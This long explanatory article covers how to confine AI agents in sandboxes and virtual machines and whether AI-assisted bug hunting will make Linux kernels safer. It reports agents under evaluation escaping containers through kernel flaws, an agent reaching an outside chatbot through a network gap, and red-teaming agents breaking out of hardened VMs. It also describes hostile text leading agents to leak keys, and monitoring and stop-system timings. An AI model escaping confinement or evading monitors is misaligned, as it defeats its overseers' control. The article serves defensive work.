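Others think an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) introduces the Trail of Bits test with the words "It won't work". Trail of Bits says, more specifically, that nobody should rely on an off-the-shelf virtual machine against a capable agent. It recommends virtual machine monitors such as Firecracker, a distribution with fast updates, time limits and a fresh environment for each use.

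According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one of the flaws the agent found was in a feature that only Windows XP and 2003 need, and that the project should retire it. Removing such features would make QEMU safer, but only one of the four flaws used in the final attack was in that feature. Two of the others were in KVM, which Firecracker also uses.

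Edera goes further in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, arguing that Firecracker simulates fewer devices but still exposes KVM, which is inside a large kernel that every guest on the machine shares. It also warns that Kata Containers uses QEMU by default, so a product's name may not reveal how much code it exposes. Edera sells a competing hypervisor, which Trail of Bits has audited. The crash in the Firecracker test and the leak from Vercel's sandboxes both support Edera's main point about the shared kernel, though the leak came through networking code, not KVM.

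Much of this disagreement is about which kind of agent the virtual machine has to confine. Virtual machines have a good record with agents that make mistakes or run somebody else's kernel exploit, but an ordinary QEMU machine on a slowly updated host has already failed to confine an agent that could spend 12 hours looking for flaws itself. There is least evidence about a fully updated Firecracker host with nested virtualization off. GPT-5.6-Cyber did not escape from Firecracker even on a host that lacked some fixes, but OpenAI had a newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, by October, and Trail of Bits has not reported testing it.

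## What should people who run agents change?

A developer who uses a coding assistant should turn on its sandbox, keep valuable passwords and keys out of the sandbox, limit its network access and install kernel updates promptly. A laboratory that tests models able to write their own exploits needs much more, including a virtual machine for each agent, no route to the internet, and outside monitoring that can stop an agent automatically.

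An agent escapes through a kernel flaw only if the flaw is present, the agent can reach it, a working exploit exists, the exploit's effect extends beyond the sandbox, and something tries it. Most of the measures below make one of these conditions less likely. The last two measures mainly limit the damage.

| Measure | Effect on an escape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling out unused kernel features | The flaw is absent | Building and maintaining a custom kernel |
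| Rapid updates | The flaw is absent sooner | Restarts and occasional breakage |
| Narrower system call filters | The agent cannot reach the flaw | Some programs stop working |
| Disabling unprivileged user namespaces | The agent cannot reach the flaw | Some sandboxes and desktop programs stop working |
| Restricted network access | The agent cannot download an exploit | Maintaining a list of permitted sites |
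| Short-lived environments | The agent has less time to write an exploit | Repeated setup and lost work |
| A separate kernel for each agent | The exploit affects only that kernel | Speed, memory and compatibility |
| No valuable credentials inside | An escaped or hijacked agent has less to steal | Setting up a proxy for each service |
| Monitoring from outside | Someone can stop the agent early | Computing power and staff time |

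### Coding assistants on a developer's computer

To limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, developers should use a sandbox that lets it write only to the project folder, keep backups, and withhold access to production databases. *Sandlock* (2026) proposes a sandbox that also captures the agent's file changes so the user can preview them before keeping or discarding them. The sandbox is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because setting up a container or microVM can take far longer than running a short script. It relies on the host's kernel, so it offers little protection against a kernel flaw that the agent can reach.

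Hostile text can make an agent send secrets to an attacker without a kernel flaw. Red Hat's July 2026 benchmark tested this threat and a kernel exploit on three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in a virtual machine, one in a policy sandbox with rules for files, system calls and the network, and one in a policy sandbox inside a virtual machine.

| Setup | Sending API keys to an attacker | Copy Fail exploit |
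|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Keys leaked | Contained |
| Policy sandbox only | Blocked | Reached another container |
| Both | Blocked | Contained |

The testers themselves ran the command that sends the keys, assuming hostile text had already fooled the model, so the result doesn't depend on how cautious the model is. Red Hat sells the virtual machine software it tested and tried only one kernel exploit, but the outcome is what we would expect from the two designs.

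The policy in that test allowed connections only to the server running the model. A developer's agent usually also needs package registries and code-hosting sites, and hostile text might lead the agent to send data out through one of those. *Sandlock* argues for rules that cover the type of request and the page as well as the site, which could let an agent download from a site without uploading to it. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request, which takes more setup and breaks some programs.

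A sandbox that contains no real keys can't leak them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design in which each job runs in its own Firecracker virtual machine, which holds only a placeholder for each key. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host swaps in the real key, but only for listed sites and only in one part of the request. The proxy removes the key from any reply. While it runs, a hijacked agent can still use the service through the proxy, so the key should have only the permissions the task needs.

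The model's instructions also matter, and they are easy to change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym evaluations. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. This setup makes an escape attempt less likely, but hostile text may override the instructions.

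Codex also offers an auto-review mode, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to records of its July evaluations and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each evaluation. Auto-review probably provides better protection than relying on a user who approves 93% of prompts.

Hostile text may also carry a ready-made kernel exploit, so developers need to install updates and restart promptly. Anyone who lets an agent run unfamiliar code should put it in a virtual machine, though this can interfere with their work. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of what a user could do inside them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 and failed four, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12. SideKernel's own developers ran the comparison, and some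 of the other products serve different purposes, so the ranking deserves some caution.

### Servers that many people share

The administrator of a shared server has to reduce the number of kernel flaws that a container can reach, because careful instructions to a model don't help against an attacker who rents a container on that server.

Compiling out a feature means building the kernel without that feature's code, which also removes any flaws in it. E2B's guest kernels, for example, never contained the module with the Copy Fail flaw. The administrator has to work out which features the agents' programs need and rebuild the kernel for every update. This is too much work for one laptop, but a company with thousands of identical virtual machines can use the same kernel in all of them. It takes less work to keep the distribution's kernel and stop it from loading unused modules. That would have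 blocked both Dirty Frag flaws, but it doesn't protect against flaws in code that is always loaded.

A narrower system call filter leaves the flaw in the kernel but stops the agent from reaching it. An administrator can run normal jobs with the filter set to record calls, then block those that never appear, though a rare task that needs a blocked call may fail later. Administrators may also overestimate how much a block would break and leave the filter too loose. Red Hat says blocking the kernel's cryptography interface would break encryption libraries. But Docker had already blocked it, and the breakage described earlier came from blocking an older, more general call.

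Turning off unprivileged user namespaces also keeps an agent from reaching some flaws. This is difficult on a laptop, where bubblewrap needs those namespaces, but easier on a server, where a privileged program can set up each container in advance. Jobs that build container images or run a browser may still need an exception.

Rapid updates protect against flaws that are already public. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used one such flaw, in the kernel, to leave a container. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in late August and recommended that organisations fix it by 30 August. This recommendation applies whether or not a machine runs agents. It left about three days for a kernel update, which is very little time, but anyone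 who waited for the listing had already been exposed for more than five weeks after the agents used the flaw.

Even with weekly updates, a machine may have an unpatched flaw most of the time. A server that runs code for several customers should therefore also give each customer a separate kernel.

### What stronger isolation costs

Red Hat's benchmark measured protection but not speed. *Airlock* (2026) measured how a different agent sandbox affects speed by giving tasks to the agent program OpenClaw with and without the sandbox.

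| Average per task | Without Airlock | With Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |

The user notices only the smaller increase, because the agent spends more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. Tasks that used the network heavily slowed down more than tasks that mainly used the disk, which barely slowed down. Recording the agent's activity in a ledger added another 4% to the total time. These figures come from the sandbox's developers. The overall slowdown could be larger for a task with long local computations and few model calls.

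How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence is about 20% to 40% slower, which matters more to a coding agent that builds large projects. For work that mainly uses the processor, such as training a small model, gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports minimal extra time.

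Incompatibility can be a bigger problem than lost speed. Build tools sometimes depend on small details of Linux's system calls that gVisor may handle differently. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. To reach that scale, they compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and made targeted fixes. A small company could use gVisor without doing all this, but it should test its own build tools first.

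Short-lived environments add setup time to every job. Starting a Firecracker virtual machine takes a fraction of a second, but loading a job's libraries and data can take much longer. *Readie* (2026) describes cutting this delay by keeping snapshots with common libraries and data already in memory. For each new script, the system picks the most suitable snapshot and clones a container from it. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both startup time and total time. A virtual machine snapshot can save time in the same way, but it preserves the guest's kernel, so the operator has to make a new snapshot after every kernel update.

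Deleting the environment after each job helps most against an agent that has to develop its own attack, since a ready-made exploit may need only seconds. In Trail of Bits' test, the agent needed about 12 hours for its most complex escape. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that work unless the agent could save its notes elsewhere. Deleting a container does not undo changes an attacker has made to the host's cached files through a flaw such as Copy Fail, whereas deleting a virtual machine discards the guest's cache.

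### Laboratories that test cyber-capable models

Laboratories sometimes have to remove ordinary protections to find out what a model can do. OpenAI ran its July evaluations without the filters and instructions that customers get, so it relied more on confinement and monitoring.

OpenAI first responded to the July escape by requiring microVMs for all workloads in the affected research service and initially blocking all their outbound network access. If each agent had had its own kernel, the exploit would probably have given control of only one agent's virtual machine. OpenAI later required virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted model code in its research environment.

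Cutting an agent's direct connection to the internet is not enough if the agent can reach another service that has one. OpenAI therefore isolated, restricted or replaced the services its agents shared. It also set up two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so a mistake in one should not open a way out. Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted by The Stack, recommends a simpler arrangement for software packages. The agent asks for a package, and a person or another agent outside the sandbox puts it in a read-only location. The agent then needs no network access to install it, but may have to wait for each new package.

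Even at OpenAI, these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused frontier models' work in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August.

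Monitoring continually uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems for investigation. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The response to an alert was not fast enough in September 2026, when an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, so people shut the run down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

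*Control Room* says that OpenAI now has a central stop system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This works even if the agent controls the machine it runs on, because the model runs elsewhere and the agent needs its output to choose the next step. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so operators also need a way to shut down or disconnect the machine. If the stop system fails, model output stops, which is safer than letting agents run unsupervised, but a fault in that one system also halts research.

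Even stopping an agent within 35 seconds cannot prevent every escape, because the GhostLock exploit took about five seconds. In September, OpenAI needed 12 minutes just to notice the problem. Monitoring is more useful for limiting what an agent does after it escapes.

OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers of confinement for research: a sandbox that limits permissions, a virtual machine, and a barrier between the cluster and the internet. Training runs have no live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out, and a system monitors everything that frontier models do in research. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

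Confinement matters less once employees start using a model in their daily work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal chat. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. It gives several reasons for stricter confinement during research: a model may not have finished its safety training, experiments may use very large groups of agents, and nobody reviews each action. A smaller laboratory has the same reasons to be strict, but can probably use a simpler setup of dedicated machines with no customer data, useful credentials or outside connection.

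EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its new confinement is unbreakable. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that its red-teaming agents, which try to break the company's own defences, had found escapes from hardened virtual machines. GPT-5.6-Cyber had failed to escape from Firecracker in Trail of Bits' test, but a laboratory should not assume that stronger models will fail too.

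### The dispute over what went wrong

Some security engineers think the July events have an ordinary explanation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment it had not designed for that. The agents had separate containers, but they could all reach one shared service with internet access, and many used the same credentials for it. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that someone will eventually break the sandbox, so they limit the damage in advance. Horatau thinks most of what OpenAI presents as evidence of the models' capability resulted from the models and a weak environment together.

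The kernel flaw used in the escape was public and already fixed upstream, so an updated kernel would have stopped the exploit. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned in a public talk on 1 July that a model might try to exploit a kernel flaw, and that he recommended microVMs over containers and gVisor. OpenAI made microVMs mandatory for the research service only after the escape.

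OpenAI emphasises its models' current capabilities more. Its technical report says organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Agents can work on a problem for days, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", and Brockman writes in *The Defender’s Window* that OpenAI "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

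OpenAI's explanation accounts for the parts of the incident that faster patching would not have prevented, where the agents used flaws nobody had known about. It also explains why a shared service or a late update, which many companies tolerate, can now be so dangerous. OpenAI has an obvious interest in emphasising its models' abilities over its own mistakes, but its report says that basic measures such as separation and limited permissions remain essential.

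Later evidence supports both views. The September failure began with an ordinary gap in network filtering. The October escapes from hardened virtual machines are harder to blame on neglect, and they suggest that a capable agent may get past defences that a careful team has strengthened.

The two explanations lead to different maintenance plans. If ordinary gaps were the whole problem, a team could fix them and check again occasionally. But if capable agents can find a new gap soon after it appears, the team has to keep testing, as OpenAI now does with its own models. A developer with a coding assistant can manage with occasional checks, but a laboratory that deliberately runs cyber-capable agents needs to test continually.

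## Will AI-assisted discovery eventually make kernels safer?

AI-assisted discovery will probably make up-to-date kernels safer in the long run, if defenders search at least as well as attackers and remove flaws faster than new code adds them. Nobody knows how long that will take, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the Linux kernel still has. Machines that miss updates may become less safe in the meantime.

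### Why defenders may win

Any version of the kernel has a finite number of flaws, and each correct fix removes one permanently. Defenders can also search new code before releasing it, and attackers can't use flaws that never reach real machines. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI reports finding five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them, leaving attackers little time to exploit them.

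Carlini and colleagues base Anthropic's optimism on the history of fuzzing. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Today fuzzers are a standard part of defence, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz use them to test important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will also end up helping defenders more than attackers, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before new code ships.

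They also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". Anthropic therefore first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Fuzzing is an imperfect comparison because a fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit it. A model can do both, so it helps attackers more than fuzzers did. It also helps defenders more because it can draft the fix, but they still have to review the fix and install it on every machine.

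### Why they may not

A search can exhaust only the flaws its method can find. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw there that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. A stronger model may find such flaws in code that today's models have searched thoroughly. Discoveries could then slow as each model runs out of flaws it can find, and jump again when a better model arrives.

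Developers also keep adding exploitable flaws. By Little's law, the average number in the kernel equals the number added per year times the average number of years each one lasts. Suppose developers add 300 a year. If a flaw lasts five years on average, the kernel contains about 1,500 of them. If AI searches cut that to one year, the number eventually falls to 300, and at one month it falls to 25. Faster discovery helps a great deal in this example, but the number never reaches zero while developers keep adding flaws.

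Even a thorough search by defenders may leave enough flaws for an attacker to exploit. Suppose a kernel has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 900, and an attacker finds a random 50 of the original 1,000. On average, five of those 50 still work, and the chance that the defenders have fixed all 50 is about 1 in 200. The defenders do much better if the attacker uses the same model as they do, because the attacker will mostly find flaws they have already fixed. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to each new model, but early access does not help against an attacker with a stronger model or a different method.

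Fixes protect only the machines that receive them. Attackers can study each fix to find the flaw in older kernels, so machines that aren't updated can become easier to attack even as the newest kernel becomes safer.

### Were flaws running out before AI?

Researchers were already arguing about this two decades ago. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding and publishing flaws reduces the total harm from attacks. Suppose a defender finds a flaw that nobody else knows. If the defender publishes it along with a fix, attackers will use it on machines that have not been updated, causing harm C_pub. If the defender keeps quiet, there is some probability p that an attacker finds the flaw later. The attacker then uses it in secret, causing harm C_priv, until it becomes public and causes C_pub as well. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only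 if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, the probability p that a second person finds the same flaw has to be above 80%. This probability depends on how many flaws there are, and it is low when there are very many.

Rescorla used a public database of flaws to look for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He followed four operating-system releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), and none showed a statistically significant fall in the rate at which people found flaws. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they first appeared in a product. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

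When he pooled all the data, which exaggerates any decline, half the flaws disappeared in roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years. He concluded that the supply might not be shrinking at all, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery. But each release had only 39 to 111 flaws, so his tests could easily have missed a slow decline.

Whelan (2004), replying on a security mailing list in *Paper announcement*, compared this reasoning to that of a sailor on a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level has not dropped. The comparison fits a kernel that keeps gaining new code, but it fits Rescorla's data less well because he studied individual releases that developers were no longer adding much to.

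AI has changed both sides of Rescorla's inequality. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Rescorla called the frequency of independent rediscovery an open question. Every day, the kernel's security team now sees different people report the same bug, so p, the chance of rediscovery, is probably much higher than he assumed, which favours publishing. But C_pub, the harm that follows publication, has probably risen too, since an agent can turn a public fix into an attack within a day. Fixing a flaw before release avoids the question of whether to publish, because the flaw never reaches users' machines.

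### OpenBSD's old flaws

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* with better data from a single system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority. If even OpenBSD was not running out of flaws, less careful projects presumably were not either. They used the project's history to find when each of 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, had entered the code.

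Of these, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998, when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to report half of them. By the end, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, based on a statistical model. That implies about 42 of roughly 129 were still hidden.

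The study could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lost interest in old code, reports would fall even though the flaws remained. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

Later work supports a slow decline. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* first estimated a faster decline, but according to a note now on the paper, the larger data set shows it starting later and proceeding more slowly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became more secure with age, but today's developers do not necessarily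 write more secure code. New code can therefore keep introducing flaws at the old rate even as old code improves.

Claude Mythos Preview has since found a 27-year-old flaw in a networking feature that OpenBSD added in 1998, so the flaw went undetected throughout both study periods. OpenAI's models found another OpenBSD flaw, 23 years old, that gives an ordinary user root access. These discoveries are consistent with Ozment and Schechter's estimate that dozens of old flaws remained unfound. But they show why a falling number of reports is weak evidence that code is nearly clean, since people may have found most of what their tools could detect.

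### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how long zero-day flaws stay secret. It draws on unusually direct evidence from a private group of exploit developers, who provided data on 207 exploits for zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart made the estimate by checking which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

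| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average life of an exploit after the group found the flaw | 6.9 years |
| Time by which a quarter had become public | 1.5 years |
| Flaws that others found and published within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Flaws that others found and published within a year | 5.76% |
| Flaws that others found and published over the whole 14 years | About 40% |

The yearly figure of 5.76% may be too low. If exploits become public at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13% should become public each year. The two results use different parts of the data. The average life is based on only 127 exploits whose status was clear, while the yearly figure is the median across years for a larger set that includes uncertain cases. Both figures also miss anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, as a criminal or an intelligence agency would.

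Even at 13%, two parties seldom found the same flaw within a year. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be because flaws are plentiful, very hard to find, or both. They also suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers used different techniques, and note that people who use the same technique may find the same flaw even when it is hard to find.

Several groups now find the same kernel flaw within days of one another, far more often than we would expect from the RAND data. This could mean that the supply of flaws is small, or that the groups are using similar AI models.

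### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. According to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, the security researcher Dan Geer applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software flaws about a decade ago.

Suppose one search finds n₁ flaws, a second finds n₂, and m flaws turn up in both. If the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the first search's share of the second list should be about the same as its share of all N flaws. So m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, which gives

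N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 20, or 400. Together the two searches found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain.

The assumption that every flaw is equally easy to find fails when models are similar, because the same flaws tend to be easy for all of them. Suppose a kernel has 1,000 flaws, 200 of which are easy for such models to find. Each of two models finds half of those 200 but only 5% of the other 800.

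| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kernel | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by each model | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Found by both | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The formula gives 140 × 140 / 52, or about 377, which is little more than a third of the true number. The estimate is too low because both models find the same easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily. An attacker with a different method could still find many of the remaining flaws.

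The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team searches network code and another searches graphics drivers, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. The same happens if the teams fail to recognise duplicates, which is a known problem with kernel crashes. And if maintainers fix the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the second team can't find any of them again.

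Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Linux flaws OpenAI's July and October searches both found, or how many OpenAI and Anthropic both found. Estimates of the total number of flaws depend heavily on this overlap. If the two OpenAI searches had covered the same unpatched code, 100 shared flaws would imply a total of about 1,600, while 20 would imply about 7,900. Fadilpašić notes that a third of the October flaws were under public discussion, but that share can't be used to measure the overlap, because some may have been public only because OpenAI had reported them.

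Kroah-Hartman's check of the Claude Mythos reports provides slightly more direct evidence. Of the 41 reports that described real bugs, 15 (about 37%) covered bugs that had already been fixed. That figure may overstate the share of bugs within the model's reach that other people had found, because the model worked from old fixes and so searched where others had already looked.

### Did three months of fixes make flaws harder to find?

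OpenAI's October search found 948 exploitable flaws, compared with 166 in July, and each one cost less than half as much to find. If fixes were quickly using up the supply of flaws, the later search should have found fewer for the same money. In June, an earlier model had produced only 24 exploits of this kind, but that figure counts only the cases, out of hundreds of suspected problems, for which it automatically wrote working programs.

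This is good evidence that the July search was far from finding all the kernel's flaws. If all the October flaws already existed in July and the two lists do not overlap, the July search found at most 15% of the flaws that existed then. Fixing all 166 flaws found in July would have left almost as many as before, and the improvement in the model could easily have hidden the reduction.

Comparing the searches does not show whether flaws are running out, because the model and the budget also changed between them. The model could have improved while the number of remaining flaws fell. The rise in CVEs does not answer the question either, since better searching raises the count whether or not the kernel is getting safer.

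A fair test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could rerun the July model on the October kernel, with the same budget and the same parts of the code. If it found far fewer flaws, fixes would have reduced the number of flaws this model can find. Running the October model on the July kernel would show how much of the increase came from the model. A commenter in the FreeBSD forum thread *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) proposes a similar test, running current models on Linux 6.9 to 6.19 to see how many flaws people missed at the time.

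### AI review before code is merged

Reviewing each change before it enters the kernel reduces the number of new flaws, whatever happens to the old ones. If a reviewer caught half of all new exploitable flaws, and the rest lasted as long as before, the kernel would eventually have half as many exploitable flaws.

The main example of AI-assisted early review is Google's Sashiko. According to *AI Bug Reports*, Roman Gushchin developed it, and in April 2026 it found CVE-2026-31652, a use-after-free that human reviewers had missed. A kernel flaw with a CVE number has usually passed review already, so this case is weaker evidence for early review than it seems.

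One success is also not enough to estimate how often Sashiko catches vulnerabilities. Even a high catch rate would not be enough if nobody had time to act on the warnings, which is already a problem with Sashiko's other findings. An attacker with a later model may find vulnerabilities that an earlier model missed, so developers would need to review old changes again whenever a much better model appears.

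### Writing new code in Rust

Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its developers wrote more of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Android includes much more than a kernel, so the same change may not occur in Linux.

How much Rust helps also depends on which mistakes a project makes. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small analysis that its author calls too limited for firm conclusions, found that most of OpenBSD's security bugs were not memory errors. Rust would not have prevented a missing permission check, for example. A kernel written in Rust would also need some "unsafe" code, the kind in which Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor.

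For Linux, the larger limit is the existing code, because writing new drivers in Rust does not fix the flaws in the roughly 40 million lines already there. A full rewrite would take many years and could introduce new logic errors.

### Removing old drivers

Deleting a driver removes all its flaws, including undiscovered ones. According to a report quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread, the large number of AI bug reports was a driving factor in this year's removals of obsolete kernel code.

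The gain in safety is limited because most machines never load these drivers. According to the same report, many AI-found bugs are in old and obscure drivers, where their impact is often minimal. Removing these drivers mainly saves maintainers time, which they can spend on the parts of the kernel that every machine uses. People who still own the hardware may stay on an old kernel and miss later security fixes.

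### Formally verified kernels

Searching for flaws cannot show that none are left, but formal verification can rule out certain kinds. Researchers write a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then construct a mathematical proof that its code always follows the specification. A computer checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. The proof covers roughly 10,000 lines of C and shows that the code follows its specification, which excludes bugs such as out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free. The work took around 20 person-years. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and it cannot detect errors in the specification itself.

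Linux is about 4,000 times larger than seL4 and changes every day, so nobody can realistically prove all of it correct by the method used for seL4. seL4 stays small by leaving out most of what Linux provides, including file systems and most drivers, which run as ordinary programs outside the verified kernel. A coding agent needs Linux tools, so an operator would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. An agent that took over that virtual machine could escape it only through a flaw in the hardware, the unverified programs that serve the virtual machine, or the operator's configuration.
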